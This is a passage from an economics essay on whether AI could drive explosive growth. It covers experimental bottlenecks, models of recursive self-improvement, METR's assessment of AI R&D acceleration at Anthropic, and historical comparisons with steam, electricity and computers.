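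In their formula, scientific productivity is the product of productivity at the four stages. Doubling any one of them doubles the total, however slow the others are, so the formula looks as optimistic as a Cobb-Douglas function. But the first three terms are essentially chances of success, which can't exceed 100%. As designs get better, testing eventually becomes the only stage that can still improve, as in the earlier example of hospitals that can test only 100 drugs a year.

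In medicine, testing is hard to speed up. AI can screen a library of molecules on a computer, but researchers running a clinical trial still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results. Agrawal and colleagues expect such trials to limit progress even where AI transforms drug design. They cite evidence that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold appeared, to check and interpret its predictions.

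### Whether better experiments can replace more experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that abundant AI thinking would make each experiment far more informative. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the best ones and analysing the results.

Better experimental design could greatly reduce the number of experiments needed to make a discovery. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 soil additives raises crop yields, and the additives don't interfere with each other. Testing them one at a time takes over a thousand plots. A researcher could instead give each additive a different ten-digit code of zeros and ones, then treat the first plot with every additive whose first digit is one, the second plot with every additive whose second digit is one, and so on. The plots with higher yields show which digits of the working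 additive's code are ones, so ten plots are enough to identify it.

In crop research, good experimental design can replace almost all the plots, but the researcher still has to wait for the harvest. If each year's question depends on the previous year's answer, a decade allows only ten rounds of experiments, however much thinking goes into each.

Researchers can't combine treatments as freely in clinical trials, because patients can't take 512 medicines at once. Trials are also slower. One that measures survival may take five years, so two successive rounds may take a decade.

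Simulation could avoid the wait if it were accurate enough. Researchers at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum chemistry simulations to build a model that searches for materials able to capture carbon dioxide from the air. According to Agrawal and colleagues, critics said that the materials it selected did not bind the gas well enough, and one wished the team "had computed a bit less and thought a bit more". One of the researchers replied that the aim had been to test methods, not to identify materials conclusively. Researchers still have to make a material and measure it to find out whether the simulation was right. A simulator of the human body would likewise have to be checked against the slow trials it was meant to replace.

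Cancer research suggests that choosing better trials could help a great deal. Bloom and colleagues count 14 times as many published cancer trials in 2006 as in 1975. Yet the years of life saved per trial, for every 100,000 people, fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. If a shortage of trials had been the main obstacle, the extra ones should have achieved more. The totals don't show whether many of them tested unpromising treatments, which better judgement could have screened out, or whether the remaining cancers are harder to treat, in which case better judgement would make fewer trials unnecessary.

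Some of the delay in medicine comes from regulation rather than biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the FDA's advisers met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Legislators could shorten that wait, but they couldn't shorten the years it takes to see whether a treatment keeps people alive.

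## AI research carried out by AI

Research on AI software avoids many of the delays that hold up medicine, such as recruiting patients. An AI system can propose a new training method, try it on a small model and read the results within hours or days. If the method makes AI more efficient, the same chips can run more AI systems doing research, which then look for further improvements. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a loop of this kind would lead to an "intelligence explosion". People now call the loop recursive self-improvement, and most models of it hold the number of chips fixed to see whether better software alone could make progress accelerate.

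Each improvement supplies more researchers, but it also uses up one of the easier discoveries. The semi-endogenous equation shows which effect wins. Let $A$ now stand for the efficiency of AI software, measured by how much research labour a unit of compute supplies. Once AI can do all the research, a stock of compute $C$ supplies research effort $S = CA$, so

$$\dot A = \alpha\,(CA)^{\lambda}\,A^{1-\beta} = \alpha\, C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

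*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that the outcome depends on the exponent $1+\lambda-\beta$. As software improves, the growth rate rises if the exponent is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The table assumes that $\lambda$ is 0.6 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
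| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 13% shorter | The same | 15% longer |
| Time for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Time for twenty doublings | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |

With $\beta$ at 0.4, the doublings take 1 year, 0.87 years, 0.76 years and so on, and infinitely many fit into 7.7 years. Efficiency would then become infinite, at a point mathematicians call a singularity. Nobody expects that to happen, so the equation must stop applying by then. With $\beta$ at 0.8, software keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly.

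Growth is therefore explosive if the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1. In the long run, this ratio equals the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Researchers can therefore estimate it without knowing $\lambda$ or $\beta$ separately, by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the past growth rate of effort. For American technology as a whole, the values that MacAskill and Moorhouse use imply a ratio of only 0.31.

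AI software has done much better. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that its progress has probably outpaced the growth in research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, collects estimates whose central values include 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Most such estimates have uncertainty ranges that extend below 1, so the data are consistent with both the first and last columns of the table.

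### Whether experiments need more chips

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If the number of chips is fixed and thinking can't replace experiments, extra researchers will soon have nothing to run their experiments on. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out how the condition for explosive growth changes with the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and experimental compute.

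| σ between labour and experimental compute | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | λ, multiplied by labour's weight in research, is greater than β |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

With $\lambda$ at 0.6 and $\beta$ at 0.4, growth explodes if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, it explodes only if labour's weight is more than two thirds. If σ is below 1, it could explode only if $\beta$ were negative, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

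The estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, are based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The data run from 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When compute was measured directly, σ was 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes. When it was measured by the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

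The same history can support both answers. Suppose researchers' pay stays constant, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and the largest models come to need a hundred times as much compute. A company responds by buying a hundred times as much research compute per researcher. Measured in raw compute, a tenfold fall in price led to a hundredfold rise in quantity, so σ is 2. But a full-size experiment now costs ten times as much, and the company still runs the same number per researcher, so σ is 0 when measured in experiments.

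Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no annual figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make their second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

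Better software doesn't relieve a shortage of full-size experiments, because it improves the experiments and the full training runs in the same proportion. Learning more from each experiment would help. Companies can already learn something about large models by testing small ones, but this would affect whether growth explodes only if AI researchers kept getting better at it.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. The models worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data, with 40 hours on a single high-end chip for each attempt. A separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each problem was the standard for comparison.

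To reach the same score, the experts needed 2.3 times as much experimental compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before. If the skill carries over to full-size research, it would have much the same effect as a growing supply of chips, and fixed hardware would limit research less than a low σ suggests.

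The final scores have improved much less dramatically, doubling relative to the experts' scores every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. Models have therefore got faster at reaching a good result, but their best results have not improved any faster than before. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. Putting the three-month trend into an existing forecasting model raised its probability of a singularity driven by experimental judgement alone from 51% to 88%, but that calculation extends a trend less than a year old.

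### Efficiency and the range of tasks

Ord's exponent applies once AI can do all the research. Until then, human researchers do some of the tasks, and in Tadepalli's model progress depends on improvements in both AI efficiency and AI capability. Greater efficiency means that the chips supply more AI labour for tasks AI can already do. Capability here means the share of research tasks that AI can do.

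Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of another 300. All tasks matter equally, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5. The last column shows how many human researchers would achieve the same without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour, in researchers | Equivalent human team |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 300 |
| 50% | Unlimited | 400 |
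| 100% | 300 | 400 |
| 90% | 3,000 | 2,700 |

In the second row, unlimited efficiency raises the research team's productivity by only a third, because people still have to do half the tasks. In the third row, complete automation also raises it by only a third, because it spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. In the last row, both improve together and the team becomes nine times as productive.

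A software explosion requires each kind of improvement to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which Tadepalli expresses as two ratios that must both exceed 1. One of them, the efficiency ratio, is the $\lambda/\beta$ of the simpler model. Each year, AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient and research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. Measured in doublings, this growth gives an efficiency ratio of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

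The capability ratio is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Given how task lengths are distributed, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. After removing the part of the trend that came from larger training runs, Tadepalli gets a capability ratio of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. This method assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it, but some short tasks, such as deciding which result to trust, may stay difficult for longer.

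Both central estimates exceed 1, but an explosion requires both ratios to exceed 1 at the same time. This happened in 49% of 200,000 simulations with varied inputs. Tadepalli says this figure is not a probability, because the input ranges were chosen to span the published evidence and the model omits experimental compute. The more informative result is that efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that progress range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year, so measuring it well would reduce uncertainty about an explosion more than measuring any other input in the model.

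### How short a research cycle can get

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps. A person or an AI must design, train and deploy each new version before it can contribute to the next one. Ord proves that if this cycle has a minimum length, a singularity is impossible however large the improvement in each cycle, because only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

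A singularity may not occur even if each cycle is shorter than the last. If cycles last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity. But if each cycle takes half as long as the last, starting from one year, infinitely many fit into two years, and a singularity could occur even if every cycle improved software by the same fixed amount.

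In an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then work twice as fast and double it again in one. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the model reaches a singularity after four years. If no cycle can take less than a month, the first five doublings still take almost four years, but speed then doubles once a month. This is ordinary exponential growth with no singularity, but it multiplies speed by about 4,000 every year, which is little reassurance to anyone worried about the pace.

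Ord suggests that actual cycles range from seconds for improving the software around a model, to months for a better method of initial training, to decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. AI can shorten many of these cycles, but the shortest ones improve only a small part of the system and will probably run out of improvements first. In the table's explosive column, the tenth doubling of efficiency takes three and a half months, so a training run of several months would already be too slow for the company to keep up with the equation.

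Ord expects progress to accelerate while AI takes over from people and shortens the cycle, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. TasteVal is somewhat relevant to the middle stage. Its tests ran experiments one after another, so a model that needs half the compute also finishes in half the time.

Assuming a constant exponent $\lambda$ is also a problem, because it implies that progress can reach any speed if there are enough researchers. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. A million AI researchers would likewise need a million different useful tasks and a way to learn from each other's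 results.

Trammell's remedy is to treat the ability to divide up research as a technology in its own right, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, the earlier condition for explosive growth still applies. If it improves somewhat more slowly, the explosion takes longer. If it improves more slowly still, automation raises the growth rate but doesn't make growth accelerate indefinitely. In Trammell's model, a historical ratio below 1 would still rule out a software explosion on fixed inputs, but a ratio above 1 no longer guarantees one. He proposes giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents over a fixed period to find out when additional agents stop helping.

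### Acceleration at Anthropic in 2026

The best direct evidence on the loop comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on an index of benchmark scores 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

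METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration in AI R&D to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Even with access to that evidence, researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to interpret it.

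These figures are better evidence about research effort, $S$, than about $\lambda$ or $\beta$. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, doubling the speed of progress takes about 3.2 times as much effort, so AI may already be contributing more research labour than Anthropic's employees. The calculation is rough because a point on a benchmark index does not represent a fixed amount of efficiency. Ord warns that the same progress can look steady on one scale and accelerating on another.

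Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no strong diminishing returns and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But diminishing returns would be hard to detect this early. In the table's slowing-progress column, each doubling of efficiency reduces the growth rate by only 13%, well within METR's margin of error. The data rule out AI contributing almost nothing to AI research, but they are consistent with either explosive growth or a temporary surge.

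METR's benchmarks also test what models can do without measuring how much compute they need to do it, so they don't provide the efficiency measurement that would resolve most of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's model.

### From better software to a larger economy

With the number of chips fixed, even a software explosion would supply only cognitive labour. Jones and Tonetti calculate that an infinite supply of cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19%. If that rise came over two years, it would add about 9 percentage points to annual growth, but only during those two years.

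AI systems that do AI research might not lead to AI that can do all cognitive work. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. On other tasks, performance might level off even if software efficiency had no limit. Chips running AI systems that do research also can't be used to serve customers at the same time.

A software explosion and an economy-wide explosion also have different economic conditions. A software explosion requires only that AI research keeps producing enough extra research labour to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, explains that the economy as a whole grows explosively when every dollar it spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. A laboratory could therefore meet the first condition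 for years without its country meeting the second.

AI could also design better chips or operate the factories that make them, and both would increase the supply of AI researchers. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives subjective probabilities of 50% that the software loop would sustain acceleration by itself, 65% for the chip-design loop and 80% for the chip-production loop. Although the chip-production loop is rated most likely to succeed, it may be the slowest to start because it needs new factories.

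Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain themselves separately can sustain each other. Suppose each doubling of research effort eventually yields 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of the computing power a dollar buys. Each gain alone is less than the one doubling needed to sustain the next round. But the supply of AI labour depends on both, so it rises by 1.3 doublings, which is more than enough.

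In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine such spillovers between research fields with an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, automating all software research and only 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. This result is the strongest answer to the argument that a software explosion would leave GDP largely unchanged, because it requires very little initial automation outside software.

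The six-year figure is less certain than the mechanism. Ord argues that a singularity would require research cycles to become arbitrarily short, in both hardware and software, or at least in enough of the loop to keep it accelerating. Better software can shorten the time it takes to design a chip, but the manufacturer still has to install machines, run the first batches and find out why some fail.

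## Steam, electricity and computers as general-purpose technologies

Every major technology has required firms to install new machines and learn to use them well, and in the past this often took decades. Steam engines, electric motors and computers eventually spread to most industries, and economists call them general-purpose technologies. In the 1990s, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave three criteria for such a technology: many industries use it, it keeps improving for a long time, and its improvements make research in those industries more productive. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) gives the contrasting example of a better bread oven, which helps only bakers.

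A general-purpose technology differs from an ordinary input in its effect on other industries' research. An electric motor is an input, and a factory that already has enough motors gains little from another. But Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, in a passage quoted in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003), observed that motors cut energy bills and also let engineers design more efficient factories. In a production function, the motors belong to capital ($K$), while the new designs raise productivity ($A$). Someone who studied only the motors would correctly find diminishing returns but miss most of the gain.

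AI seems to meet the criteria for a general-purpose technology, but some more clearly than others. Many firms already use it, and it is still improving quickly. The evidence that it prompts inventions in other industries is thinner and comes mostly from science and software. Kishtainy thinks AI probably qualifies.

However, we can infer little about a technology's effect on growth from the label "general-purpose" alone. David and Wright mention a list of general-purpose technologies that runs from the waterwheel to lasers, and they doubt that history has been long enough for so many revolutions. Steam power, which is also on the list, added almost nothing to British growth for sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769.

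### Steam

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts measured steam's contribution to growth as the sum of two effects. The first is the growth in steam power per worker, multiplied by steam's share of national income. From 1870 to 1910, stationary steam engines accounted for 2.2% of national income and their horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, which added 0.09 percentage points to annual growth. The second is the saving from cheaper steam power, which came to 1.84% of GDP over the same forty years, or 0.05 points a year.

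The table gives Crafts's totals, which also include railways and steamships. He compared them with Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel's estimates for American computers and communications equipment.

| Technology and period | Contribution to labour productivity growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| Steam in Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
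| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Computers and communications in the US, 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

By these figures, steam raised British output per worker by about 1% in its first 70 years and by about 28% in the next 80.

The real cost of steam power fell by 2.8% a year in the eighteenth century. But so few businesses used it that the saving added only 0.005 percentage points to annual growth, as Hulten's theorem would predict for a large saving on a tiny share of spending. Steam did not match water as a source of power until 1830, when engines made up about 1.5% of the capital stock. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

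Engines also had to improve before most industries could use them profitably. Engines before Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower. Watt's burned 12.5, mid-nineteenth-century high-pressure engines burned 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century burned 2. Early steamships had to carry so much coal that they had little room for cargo, so more efficient engines also made longer voyages profitable. In 1870, steamships were profitable only on voyages of up to about 3,500 miles, but by the 1890s they could profitably sail from Britain to the Far East.

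New uses for steam power kept its returns from diminishing. Between 1760 and 1907, British steam power grew from 5,000 horsepower to almost 10 million, while the annual cost of one horsepower fell from about £33 to £4. The share of national income earned by stationary engines still rose from 0.1% to 2.2%. If engines had only pumped water out of mines, their share would probably have fallen as power became more abundant and cheaper.

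Crafts's figures leave out indirect benefits. For example, the Corliss engine supplied smoother power, which helped manufacturers build larger factories. Crafts thinks including such benefits would mostly add to steam's contribution after 1850, making the delay even more pronounced. The figures also don't measure how much slower growth would have been without steam, because investors would have put their money into something else.

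### Electricity

Electricity was similarly slow to spread. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* takes its figures from a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David. In 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. David also compared computers with electricity in *Computer and Dynamo*, to show economists puzzled by the computer that such a delay had happened before.

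*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes factories before electrification. A single steam engine or water wheel turned long steel shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, a whole room stopped work. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if another arrangement would have suited the work better.

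At first, manufacturers used electricity to turn their existing shafts. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. The mill could now get its power from a dam upriver, but the work inside went on as before. Many factories later gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The large gains came when engineers put a separate motor on every machine, which David and Wright call unit drive. Factories could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Because factory buildings no longer had to support heavy shafts, builders could make them lighter and put everything on one floor. Workers could also change one department without shutting down the rest.

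The figures Devine gives for American manufacturing show how much changed:

| Index, 1879 = 100 | 1879 | 1919 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100 | 1,222 | 1,316 |
| Hours worked | 100 | 320 | 305 |
| Output | 100 | 598 | 980 |
| Output per unit of capital | 100 | 49 | 75 |

In the forty years to 1919, capital grew much faster than labour and output per unit of capital halved, as diminishing returns would predict. Over the next ten years, manufacturers increased output by 64% with only 8% more capital and 5% fewer hours of labour. An economist in 1919 who projected the trend in capital's productivity would have predicted a further fall, but it rose.

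Factory owners had good reasons to wait, since replacing a building that still worked was rarely profitable and electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when large regional power companies were expanding. In the investment boom of the 1920s, firms built new factories designed around unit drive. According to David and Wright, manufacturing TFP grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year.

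Electricity was not the only cause of the faster productivity growth. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and industrial wages rose by 50% to 70% relative to other prices within about a decade. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. Ford's assembly line also spread to other companies. Total factor productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, which could reflect either a common technology or a common labour market. The best evidence that electricity contributed is that output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most.

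Even this surge had a limited effect on the whole economy. Over the decade, TFP rose by 76% in manufacturing but by only 14% in farming. Across the private economy it rose by about 22%, or 2% a year.

### Computers

Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Crafts thinks the remark shows how much people expected of computers. From 1974 to 1990, when productivity growth looked disappointing, computers and communications equipment already contributed more to annual productivity growth than steam had at its peak. Some of the difference is due to measurement, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and nobody has done the same for steam engines. But Crafts estimates that this adds just under 0.2 percentage points to the computer figures, too little to change the comparison.

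American labour productivity growth rose from 1.5% a year in 1991–1995 to 2.4% in 1996–2001. Information technology accounts for the whole acceleration, since everything else contributed between 0.64 and 0.68 percentage points a year in all three American periods in the table.

Output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but the surge then faded, according to *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026). In January 2005, Jovanovic and Rousseau saw reasons for optimism because information technology was still spreading and its price was falling steeply (*General Purpose Technologies*). Computing did keep getting cheaper, but Jones and Tonetti found that its share of income fell. The most likely explanation is that businesses had run short of valuable new uses for it. Steam avoided this shortage for most of the nineteenth century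 because better engines kept opening new markets.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson attribute the long waits to the "larger intangible and often unmeasured investments" that general-purpose technologies require (paper quoted in IWB Blog's *The Economic Impact of Historically Transformative Technologies*, 2019). Firms have to retrain people, redesign jobs and write new procedures, and statisticians count little of this as investment.

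Suppose a firm with 100 employees makes 100 units a year. For three years, ten of them work on redesigning the business, so output falls to 90. Productivity falls by 10% in official figures, although the firm is building something valuable. Then the ten return to their old work, and the new design raises output to 120. Measured productivity rises by a third, which overstates the improvement, because the firm gave up 30 units of output to create the design and part of the later gain is the return on that investment. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, dipping before it climbs.

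Economists can use the J-curve to explain away any disappointing productivity figure, since a technology that will never raise productivity can look the same in its early years as one that eventually will. To tell the two apart, they would have to measure the hidden investment directly. Most firms still use AI lightly, so they probably resemble the Taftville mill more than a firm halfway through a redesign. If so, current productivity figures mostly reflect how little firms have changed, and any dip caused by reorganisation may come later.

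The delay before a large effect has become shorter with each technology. Crafts puts it at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, and finds that it was shorter still for computers. Kishtainy expects AI to take effect faster than the earlier technologies, though without the spectacular growth that enthusiasts predict. Firms can also get AI over the internet without building new premises. But three cases are too few to establish a trend, and firms still have to reorganise.

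### Frey's case against an AI boom

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey thinks the United States would be lucky if AI matched even the short computer boom. Frey argues that computers sped up calculation and access to information without creating much extra work. A document found online was the same as the one in the library, and users could trust a spreadsheet's arithmetic. AI produces writing or code that can contain convincing mistakes, so checking it takes the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this extra work the "verification tax".

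If Frey is right, AI should help most where its output is easy to check. Two studies fit that prediction. An AI assistant raised productivity in customer support by about 14%, with the largest gains among novices. But experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19% longer when they could use AI tools.

The programming result comes from tools of early 2025, and newer evidence suggests the opposite. The developers He and colleagues followed eventually produced much more with AI, without a visible rise in errors. The productivity figures Frey cites, including growth of just 0.2% in a year after adjusting for the business cycle, show that AI had not yet produced a boom, but they don't rule out a later one.

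Office work also contributed less to the computer boom than Frey's comparison implies. Of the 0.89-point rise in productivity growth between 1991–1995 and 1996–2001, 0.36 points came from making computers and communications equipment more efficiently. Those gains didn't depend on whether office workers had to check anything. This strengthens Frey's conclusion, because the United States now imports much of its data-centre equipment, so other countries will get more of the equivalent gains from AI hardware.

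The history of electricity suggests that the verification tax could fall. A law firm that has AI write the first draft and a senior lawyer check every line is like a factory that installed an electric motor but kept the shafts built for steam. The firm might gain much more if software traced each citation to its source and lawyers checked only the arguments. Frey wants similar changes, including audit trails and clear standards for checking, but expects courts, regulators and insurers to adopt them slowly. His argument is therefore more convincing about the next decade than about the long run. The tax could rise, however, if firms hire fewer juniors, since fewer people would then learn enough to check AI's work.

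### Whether steady growth is a guide to AI

Electricity and computers transformed American life, yet growth in US output per head stayed at around 2% a year for more than a century. The economist Matt Clancy made this point in a 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu in Asterisk. Both estimated the chance of explosive growth if AI could do most or all human tasks, defining it as growth of at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

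These technologies may have contributed a lot to growth even though its rate stayed steady. By Crafts's figures, computers and communications equipment accounted for half of American productivity growth from 1974 to 1990 and almost three quarters from 1996 to 2001. If ideas get harder to find, growth would have slowed without new technologies to replace the old ones. AI could likewise transform most jobs while only keeping growth at 2%. A conventional growth model would then describe it well.

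Besiroglu replied that earlier technologies could not replace human labour in general, so the supply of workers and researchers still depended on births. He thinks this is why growth settled near 2%. Over a much longer period, growth accelerated after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution. In his account, larger populations had more ideas, which improved technology and allowed it to feed still more people, and this loop continued until population growth reached its biological limit. AI could restart the loop because firms can make more chips much faster than people can raise children.

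Clancy doubts that AI differs so sharply from earlier technologies, since technology has been taking over mental work for a long time. Books replaced some teaching, and electronic computers replaced the people who used to calculate by hand. Like Aghion and colleagues, he argues that automation at a steady rate can produce steady growth. Growth can explode only if automation speeds up a great deal or machines eventually do everything.

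Besiroglu agrees, and expects automation to speed up. Earlier machines each took over a narrow task, and engineers had to redesign the work around them. A single AI system could take over many tasks at once, and developers can improve it by adding compute. He expects no more than a few decades between having enough compute to automate 20% of tasks and having enough for 90%. Clancy answered that the compute used to train AI had increased 100-million-fold in a decade without visibly affecting economic growth. That was a fair point in 2023, but it is weak evidence about AI that can do most jobs, because the AI of that decade could do very few.

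After the spinning jenny made yarn cheap in Britain in the 1760s, demand for cloth grew and weavers' wages rose, because weaving had become the bottleneck in textile production. Power looms later took over weaving too, and Kishtainy recounts how hand-loom weavers ended up working 18-hour days for collapsing wages. Clancy expects AI to leave many tasks as bottlenecks, as weaving was before the power loom, while Besiroglu expects machines to take over most of these tasks within decades.

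Clancy's bottlenecks include licensing rules, crops that take a season to grow, and audiences who want live performers. He also mentions competition in which AI gives neither side an advantage, as when two rival advertisers both use it and end up with the same sales as before. None of these would prevent explosive growth on its own, but he thinks "a billion little bottlenecks" together probably would. Besiroglu answers that high growth would give people a strong reason to remove them. Clancy has the better historical evidence, since the rewards for automation have been rising for a century without making growth accelerate. But all of it comes from periods when only people could work out how to remove a bottleneck.

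*The impact of artificial intelligence* (Garfinkel 2023) argues that the closest precedents for AI that replaces people in most kinds of work are the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, not the typical general-purpose technology. Even the Industrial Revolution was slow by the standards of this debate. According to the estimates Crafts uses, British GDP growth took more than half a century to quadruple, from 0.6% a year in 1760–1780 to 2.4% in 1831–1873. A fourfold rise from 2% today would bring growth to 8% a year.

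*Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) argues that the Industrial Revolution mattered less for its early productivity growth than for a new method of invention, which sped up technological progress in the long run. AI could do the same if it makes research more productive. Its early contribution to growth would then be a poor guide to its eventual effect, as steam's was in 1800.

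## Technologies that changed how a discipline works

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing". Breeders had found a procedure, crossing inbred lines, that they could repeat to produce good varieties for different places, such as Iowa and Alabama. Agrawal and colleagues put AI in the same category, as a technology for developing new technologies.

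A technology reorganises a discipline when it changes which questions people ask, who can work on them, or which step is slowest. Doing the same task faster or at lower cost doesn't count. A word processor lets a historian finish the same book sooner, and factories that connected an electric motor to their old shafts got cheaper power without reorganising anything. A searchable archive of old newspapers does change the discipline, because it lets historians ask how the use of a word spread from town to town, which nobody could find out by reading.

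The table puts the same four questions to four disciplines.

| | Weather forecasting | DNA sequencing | Protein shapes | Mathematics in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What became cheap | Calculation | Reading DNA | Predicting a shape | Proofs |
| Returns on the old task | Each tenfold rise in computing removes a third of a degree of error | A second human genome mostly repeats the first | Accuracy is approaching its maximum | One more proof is worth less when proofs are plentiful |
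| New work | Estimating how likely each outcome is | Measuring what single cells do | Designing new proteins | Interpreting proofs that machines found |
| New limit | Measurements and computing | Knowing what the DNA does | Making and testing the designs | Human understanding and choice of problems |

### Weather forecasting

Before the mid-nineteenth century, people forecast the weather from lore and simple observations. The telegraph then let observers in different places combine their reports into maps. Numerical weather prediction, which computers made practical after 1950, divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. By one estimate, even the earliest models would have needed 204,800 people to do the sums by hand.

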